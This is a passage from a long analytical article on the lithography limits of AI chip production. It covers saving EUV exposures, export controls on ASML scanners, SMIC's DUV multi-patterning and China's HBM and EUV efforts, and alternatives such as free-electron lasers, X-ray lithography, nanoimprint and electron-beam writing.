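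The interviewer's 50 to 100 gigawatts looks too high. If all 1.8 million wafers a year went to accelerators, they could do as much arithmetic as 24 to 39 gigawatts of Rubins. That would drop to 7 to 11 gigawatts if the supporting chips in each rack also had to move to 7 nm. If the loss were only a factor of 1.45, the wafers could replace the accelerators in 78 gigawatts of Rubin systems. But the replacements would need about four times as much HBM as would be needed if all the capacity the world is adding in 2026 used Rubin systems.

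All these figures assume that nobody else needs 7 nm wafers, though makers of phones, cars and network equipment still use them. Chipmakers could build more 7 nm factories, as China is doing because it lacks EUV scanners, but those would need many immersion scanners, which are also in short supply. Existing factories could more realistically contribute perhaps 10 to 20 gigawatts' worth of computing, using about half of their 7 nm capacity. That would be a useful addition to the 72 to 101 gigawatts estimated for 2030, but would not replace EUV.

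### More chips from each EUV pass

Chipmakers can also try to make a gigawatt of chips with fewer EUV passes than the 2.03 million in Patel's estimate. The table shows what each of several changes would save on its own. The sizes of the changes are illustrative.

| Change | EUV passes saved per gigawatt | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| One EUV pass fewer on each 3 nm wafer | 55,000 | 3% |
| One EUV pass fewer on each DRAM wafer | 170,000 | 8% |
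| Yield of accelerator dies up from 60% to 80% | 80,000 | 4% |
| 350 usable HBM dies per wafer instead of 300 | 69,000 | 3% |
| A third of each accelerator die moved to a DUV process | 107,000 | 5% |

Together they would save about 21%, slightly less than their sum because some overlap. The same scanners could then print chips for 27% more gigawatts. But ASML expects the number of exposures per wafer to rise, which would add about 50% to the passes per gigawatt by 2030. These savings would offset less than half of that increase.

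When TSMC moved from N3B to N3E, it removed EUV layers partly by spacing features further apart. The SRAM cell, which had shrunk slightly in N3B, went back to the size it had in the 5 nm process. A wafer with fewer EUV passes may therefore hold less circuitry, which reduces the benefit of removing those passes.

Moving the power wires to the back of the wafer could help without this drawback. Those wires are thick enough for DUV, and removing them from the front leaves more room for signal wires, so some layers may no longer need a second exposure. TSMC will first do this in its A16 process, according to Semiconductor Engineering (2026). *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware) reports that A16 has slipped to 2027.

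Pattern shaping uses directional etching instead of a second exposure to narrow the gaps between the ends of lines. The chipmaker prints the lines too short, then directs an angled beam at the wafer to lengthen them without widening them. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, sells a machine for this. Pattern shaping saves EUV exposures only on layers that would otherwise need two, so it should help more at 2 nm and beyond than on the 3 nm wafers that Rubin uses.

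Yield is hard to improve quickly, but designers can work around defects. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells it with 132 of them switched on, so a die with a few faulty blocks is still usable. Large AI dies can therefore have higher yields than would be expected for their size.

Stacking chips lets designers reserve EUV wafers for the circuits that benefit most. AMD's MI300 accelerators, for example, have 5 nm compute dies on top of 6 nm dies that contain memory and external connections. SRAM hardly shrinks on newer processes, so moving it to an older one adds little area. TSMC plans to stack A14 dies directly on one another in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections in a given area as its 2 nm stacks.

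Larger packages reduce the losses from communication between chips. TSMC now makes packages with 5.5 times the area of a full exposure field. For 2028 it plans one with 14 times the area of the field, which would hold about ten compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM. That is two stacks per compute die, compared with four in Rubin. Larger packages would also help 7 nm chips, but Patel points out that any packaging technique that works at 7 nm would probably also work at 3 nm.

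### More work from each chip

Recent gains in how much work each chip can do have been larger than any of these savings. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the 8-bit arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold. The chips could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic capacity.

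Some of that gain came from faster memory and better networks in newer systems, and faster memory can require more EUV. Software improvements can speed up existing chips without any more EUV. Dally reports that software updates alone made A100s up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests over about two and a half years.

Using chips more efficiently may not reduce demand for them. Patel says an H100 can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, and that customers will pay far more for the newer model's output. He concludes that an H100 is worth more in 2026 than it was in 2023. If he is right, better software will increase the computing each scanner makes possible, but AI companies will still want more scanners.

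## Can China or a new firm make advanced chips without ASML's EUV scanners?

Chinese chipmakers rely on older processes because ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China. SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes AI processors with immersion DUV scanners, and a state-backed project is trying to build a Chinese EUV scanner. Companies in the United States and Japan are also working on alternatives. One wants to supply the light for ASML's scanners, and others want to print chips without them.

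### Export rules on lithography

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's sale of an EUV scanner to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The government has not allowed any EUV sales to China since.

In 2023 the Dutch government extended its export controls to the best immersion scanners. Shilov reports in *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* that ASML then lost its licence to ship two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. American rules separately bar equipment for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, and since October 2023 they have also barred some less advanced immersion scanners from certain factories.

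ASML could still sell China many other DUV machines, and Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would close most of this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the bill would ban exports of immersion scanners to any buyer in China. Providing servicing or spare parts to the factories of five named companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT, would require a licence that the US government would normally refuse. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, and Washington could extend that deadline by up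 to 90 days. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their machines. If the bill became law in late December 2026, the deadline would fall between late May and late August 2027.

In early December 2026 the bill had not become law. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, expects Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill (Zhang 2026, in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The final vote on the defence bill is due before the holidays. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that Ricketts has refused to soften his proposal and that the White House told European officials the proposal was Congress's idea. The Dutch trade minister has said that if the proposal passes, his government will ask the Trump administration not to enforce it (Bakolia, in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*).

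The ban on servicing could have more effect than the ban on sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist, told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff and take the scanners apart to learn from them. Chinese factories could therefore lose output at first while Chinese toolmakers learn faster. Immersion scanners are also scarce elsewhere, so a sales ban would leave more of them for chipmakers outside China.

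### How SMIC prints 7 nm-class chips

SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with N+3, its most advanced process. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open one of these chips and measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about 5% more than in TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV.

An immersion scanner can print lines with a pitch of about 76 nm in one exposure, twice its 38 nm half-pitch. SMIC gets below that with the film method of multi-patterning, which halves the pitch in each round. For its densest layers, SMIC appears to use two rounds:

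1. The scanner prints ridges at a pitch of 130 nm, which is easy for an immersion machine.
2. The factory coats the ridges with a film, etches away the flat parts of the film and removes the ridges. The remaining walls have a pitch of 65 nm.
3. The factory coats those walls with a second film and repeats the process, which leaves walls at a pitch of 32.5 nm.
4. Further exposures cut the long parallel lines into separate wires.

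Ahmad and Wagner infer the method from the measured pitches and from small, regular differences in line width. The ridge pitches for the metal layers in the table are calculated from their measurements.

| Layer in N+3 | Final pitch | Ridge pitch | Rounds of film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 32 nm | 128 nm | 2 |
| Lowest metal (M0) | 32.5 nm | 130 nm | 2 |
| Second metal (M1) | 38 nm | 76 nm | 1 |
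| Third metal (M2) | 40 nm | 80 nm | 1 |
| Higher metals (M4–M6) | 80–82 nm | None needed | 0 |

The second metal layer is exactly as fine as one round can make it, and the higher metal layers are just coarse enough for the scanner to print directly. SMIC has therefore used nearly all the resolution that each method offers.

### What the extra exposures cost

Making the lines takes only one exposure, however many rounds of film follow. Most of the additional exposures are for cutting the lines. In *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*, ASML's Michael Lercel told Semiconductor Engineering that immersion with double patterning reaches a 38 nm pitch only for plain lines, and that any other shape takes more exposures. According to a SemiWiki forum analysis of SMIC's two previous processes, each of the two lowest metal layers took four exposures, one for the ridges and three for the cuts.

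Chris Mack of Fractilia says in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that chipmakers traditionally expected three immersion exposures to cost about as much as one EUV exposure. By that rule, a layer that needs four immersion exposures costs only about a third more than it would with EUV. Another SemiWiki article argues that DUV double patterning is much cheaper than a single EUV exposure and uses half as much energy. The cost claim is consistent with Mack's rule, because two exposures are below his break-even point of three.

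Overlay is a harder problem. The wires in N+3's lowest metal layer are about 23 nm wide, with gaps of about 10 nm. A cut has to sever one wire without damaging its neighbours, so if its edges are aimed at the middle of the gaps, each can be off by only about 5 nm. Errors in the cut's position and size, and in the wires themselves, all have to fit within that distance. Some processes allow larger errors by making alternate lines from different materials, so that an etch removes one kind and spares the other, but this adds steps.

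Industry insiders put the yield of this approach at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times. Small losses at each step are enough to explain the difference. At the 7 nm generation, DUV takes up to 34 patterning steps where EUV takes nine. If each of the 25 extra steps spoiled 2.7% of the dies, half would be lost:

0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.50

A chipmaker with half the yield needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips, and the extra wafers cost far more than the exposures. It can lose fewer dies by spacing features further apart, but this makes each die bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

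The additional steps also take time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, so 25 more layers would add roughly four to five weeks. Engineers then wait longer to see whether a process change has worked, which slows improvements in yield.

### Whether DUV can reach 5 nm

N+3 is not yet a 5 nm process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes it as much less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner's figures put its density 18% below that of TSMC's 5 nm process.

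They think SMIC could close that gap. Its next process might remove one of the five wiring tracks that cross each cell and shrink the pitch of the third metal layer from 40 to about 35 nm. That layer would then need a second round of film, and the second metal layer probably would too. They estimate a density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm. A further process that moved power wiring to the back of the wafer might reach 164 million, similar to a version of Intel's 18A. They warn that the difficulties add up, and both processes are only designs on paper.

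China's chipmakers can still make finer patterns with their present tools. Two rounds of film can turn a 76 nm pitch into 19 nm, well below anything in N+3, and Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT hits 12nm-class DRAM milestone* reports that CXMT is already mass-producing memory with a pitch of 23.9 nm in one layer. Logic is harder because it needs many irregular cuts, while memory repeats one simple pattern. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with these tools. That is too strong as a statement about optics, but he may well be right about logic that SMIC can sell at a reasonable cost.

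Mack doubts that a 3 nm or 2 nm process could ever be economically viable without EUV. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the chief executive of ZEISS also doubts that DUV will let China compete in the long term. ZEISS makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV scanners, so he has an interest in that view, but measurements support him on performance. A low-power core in an Apple phone chip does 20% more work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5. The gap comes partly from Apple's better core design and partly from a finer process.

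Huawei plans to work around the problem by stacking logic dies, which shortens the wires between transistors. It projects a density of 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031. That figure counts every layer of the stack, so it can't be compared with the density of a single die. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that an AMD accelerator due in 2026 would reach 460 million by the same method. Stacking also doesn't reduce the number of exposures per transistor.

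### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of China's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026. These figures are an estimate from a government defending its controls and a company's production target, rather than counts of finished chips.

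Even 600,000 accelerators would be a small part of world production. SemiAnalysis has estimated that a Huawei system with 384 of them draws about 560 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator. At that rate, 600,000 would fill about 0.9 gigawatts of data centres, compared with the roughly 28 gigawatts the world is adding in 2026. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips.

A shortage of scanners doesn't explain why output is so low. Each 910C has two large logic dies. If a wafer holds 65 dies and 40% of them work, it yields 26 good dies, so making 600,000 accelerators a year takes about 46,000 wafers. Suppose each wafer needs 80 immersion exposures, and a scanner rated at 295 wafers an hour averages 45% of that. Each scanner then makes about 1.2 million exposures a year, so the work requires three or four scanners, about 1% of the DUV machines in China. SMIC also uses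 7 nm wafers for phone processors, and not every DUV machine is good enough for this work, but China clearly has the scanner capacity to print more AI chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. The United States banned exports of it to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators, which use eight stacks each. To make 600,000, Huawei would need another 2.8 million stacks from its stockpile of imported memory or elsewhere. Huawei has said that its newer Ascend 950 uses HBM of its own design, but a factory still has to make the DRAM.

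Lithography is only part of China's problem with memory chips. In June 2026 Morgan Stanley estimated that CXMT gets about a third as many bits from each wafer as its Western competitors, and attributed around a third of the shortfall to its older process. If the competitors get 100 units per wafer and CXMT gets 33, a modern process would bring CXMT to about 55. Yield and other weaknesses would have to explain the rest of the gap. Morgan Stanley also thinks CXMT can make HBM3E, the generation before the HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin, without EUV. Micron's success in making the same generation of DRAM with only DUV supports this.

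In late 2026, HBM probably limits how many AI accelerators China can make, while lithography limits how good each one is. This could change if CXMT's production grows quickly. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 70% of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030, up from 42% in 2025. SMIC is also licensing its two newest processes to another manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, so a ban that applied only to SMIC would achieve less than it once would have.

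### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to Jacobs's summary, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the team finished the prototype in early 2025, and it fills almost an entire factory floor. It can generate EUV light but, as of the report, had not produced a working chip. The team includes former ASML engineers, who copied parts of ASML's design, and Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved.

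The prototype contains parts from Nikon and Canon machines and from older ASML scanners that the project bought second-hand. Its main weakness is the optics. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics got EUV light through an optical system in early 2025, but its mirrors are less accurate and consistent than those from ZEISS. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

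Fouquet had said earlier in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. People who worry about China's progress think the prototype shows that experts elsewhere underestimate the country. China also has advantages that ASML lacked in the 2000s. Chinese engineers know that the method works and can study existing machines, and the state will pay for a scanner that no commercial buyer would want.

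A machine that only produces light still leaves most of the difficult work to be done. Salvaged parts can help engineers build one prototype, but not a production line. Tom's Hardware noted in April 2026 that China had not confirmed that even its own immersion scanner, made by the Shanghai company SMEE, was being used in production. An immersion scanner needs much of the same stage control and overlay accuracy as an EUV machine, but it doesn't need the EUV machine's vacuum or mirrors.

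Reports since then have not shown a working Chinese scanner. Bakolia says that in June 2026 American officials worried that one of ASML's own EUV scanners had reached China, and that ASML denied shipping one. A single scanner would be far more useful to engineers as a machine to copy than as a way to make chips, because it would print only about 0.3 gigawatts of AI chips a year, even if someone could run it without ASML's help.

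In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai but did not switch it on. Like ASML's sources, it fires a laser at droplets of molten metal. The company claims more than 15 W of EUV, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

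Langdao's figure of 15 W is plausible, since the source has a 1,000 W laser and a claimed conversion efficiency above 2%. But Langdao seems to measure the light at the plasma, while ASML measures it at the intermediate focus, after the collector. Only about a fifth of the light gets that far in ASML's sources. At the same ratio, Langdao would have 3 W, compared with 600 W in ASML's most powerful industrial source. If 0.4% of the 3 W reached the wafer, exposing a wafer at 30 mJ/cm² would take more than half an hour. That much power is enough for experiments on resists and masks, but not for production.

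### From prototype to production

The table compares China's known progress with ASML's. The dates for early source power come from Tom's Hardware.

| Step | ASML and its partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype that generates EUV light | 2001 | 2025 |
| About 10 W at the intermediate focus | 2007 | Not shown |
| About 40 W over long periods | 2013 | Not shown |
| 250 W | 2017 | Not shown |
| Chips in volume production | 2018–2019 | No date announced |

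ASML and its partners reached volume production 17 or 18 years after their first prototype in 2001, and 11 or 12 years after the 10 W source in 2007. At the same pace, China would reach volume production in 2036 or 2037 if its prototype is comparable to the 2007 machines, or in 2042 or 2043 if it is closer to the 2001 prototype. If it is comparable to the 2007 machines and China works twice as fast as ASML did, the date would be about 2031.

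The 2028 or 2030 target is for working chips, which can come years before a scanner that runs reliably all day. China would also need suppliers of EUV masks, resists and inspection tools. A first chip by 2030 seems possible, but volume production is more likely in the mid-2030s. Even ten Chinese scanners in 2030, each half as productive as those now in factories, would print only about 1.4 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

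### A new light source for ASML's scanners

xLight, an American start-up, wants to replace the tin plasma with a free-electron laser. A particle accelerator brings electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swerve from side to side, which causes them to emit light. The light pushes the electrons into thin slices one wavelength apart, so that their waves add up and the beam becomes much brighter. The wavelength is

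λ = (magnet period / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

where γ is the electrons' energy divided by their energy at rest, and K measures the strength of the magnets. With a magnet period of 2 cm and K = 1, light at 13.5 nm takes a γ of about 1,050, or 540 million electronvolts.

The physics is well established. The FLASH research laser in Hamburg has produced light at this wavelength since the 2000s, but with far less average power than a chip factory needs. xLight has to show that an accelerator can deliver kilowatts continuously. The company says one machine could supply up to 20 scanners, which would spread the cost but also allow one fault to stop all 20. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department announced a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in a prototype in Albany, New York. xLight hopes to have the prototype working with a scanner by 2028.

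Every scanner would still need ASML's stages and ZEISS's mirrors, so this would not break ASML's monopoly. It could make each scanner faster. In the earlier throughput model, doubling the light raises output by 45% at 30 mJ/cm² if the stages can keep up. But ASML's own 1,000 W source offers a similar gain without an accelerator next to the factory.

### Ways to replace the scanner

**X-rays.** Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, also uses an accelerator, but to make X-rays for its own lithography machine. In October 2025 it announced $100 million in funding and published images of features 12 nm wide. It plans to manufacture chips itself from 2028 instead of selling the machine.

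Companies including IBM worked on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s. They held a full-size mask just above the wafer and used X-rays to cast its shadow. Diffraction blurs the shadow by about √(wavelength × gap). With a wavelength of 1 nm and a gap of 10 µm between the mask and the wafer, the blur is 100 nm. Reducing it to 12 nm would require a gap of about 0.14 µm. Substrate would therefore need either an extremely small gap or optics that can focus X-rays over a useful area. It did not explain its method when it announced its results.

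Shorter wavelengths also make shot noise worse. A 1 nm photon carries 13.5 times as much energy as an EUV photon, so the same dose contains 1/13.5 as many photons, and the relative variation in their number is 3.7 times as large. Substrate's images suggest that it can print fine patterns, but they don't show defect rates, overlay accuracy or speed. ASML spent most of its development time on those problems. To start in 2028, Substrate would have to solve all of them and build a factory in about three years.

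**Nanoimprint.** Canon's machine puts drops of liquid resist on the wafer, presses a patterned template into them, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and peels the template off. Because the machine doesn't project an image, resolution depends on the template instead of the wavelength, and there is no shot noise from EUV photons. Canon began selling the machine in October 2023 and says it can print lines 14 nm wide, close to the 13 nm of a low-NA scanner. Canon shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, in 2024.

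Most of nanoimprint's difficulties come from pressing the template against the wafer. A trapped particle spoils an area much larger than itself and can damage the template, which then repeats the flaw in every field. The template is also the same size as the printed pattern, so its maker must write features a quarter the size of those on an optical mask. Memory chips can tolerate some of these defects because they have spare cells, and the Japanese flash-memory maker Kioxia has worked on the method with Canon for years. Large AI processors are poorly suited to it because a single repeated flaw could ruin every die on the wafer.

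An electron beam can draw finer patterns than any scanner can print, and it needs no mask. Mask makers already use electron-beam machines to write the masks for ASML's scanners, but the machines are far too slow for patterning wafers. At an assumed dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre over half the wafer's surface, one layer takes 0.011 coulombs, which a single 10-nanoampere beam would need about 12 days to deliver.

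Using many electron beams helps, but matching a scanner at 100 wafers an hour would take a total current of about 0.3 milliamperes. Electrons repel each other, so packing that much current into a small column blurs the pattern. The machine would also have to process about 80 trillion pixels a second if each pixel were 5 nm wide. The Dutch company Mapper spent years developing a machine with thousands of beams and went bankrupt in 2018. ASML bought Mapper's technology the following year.
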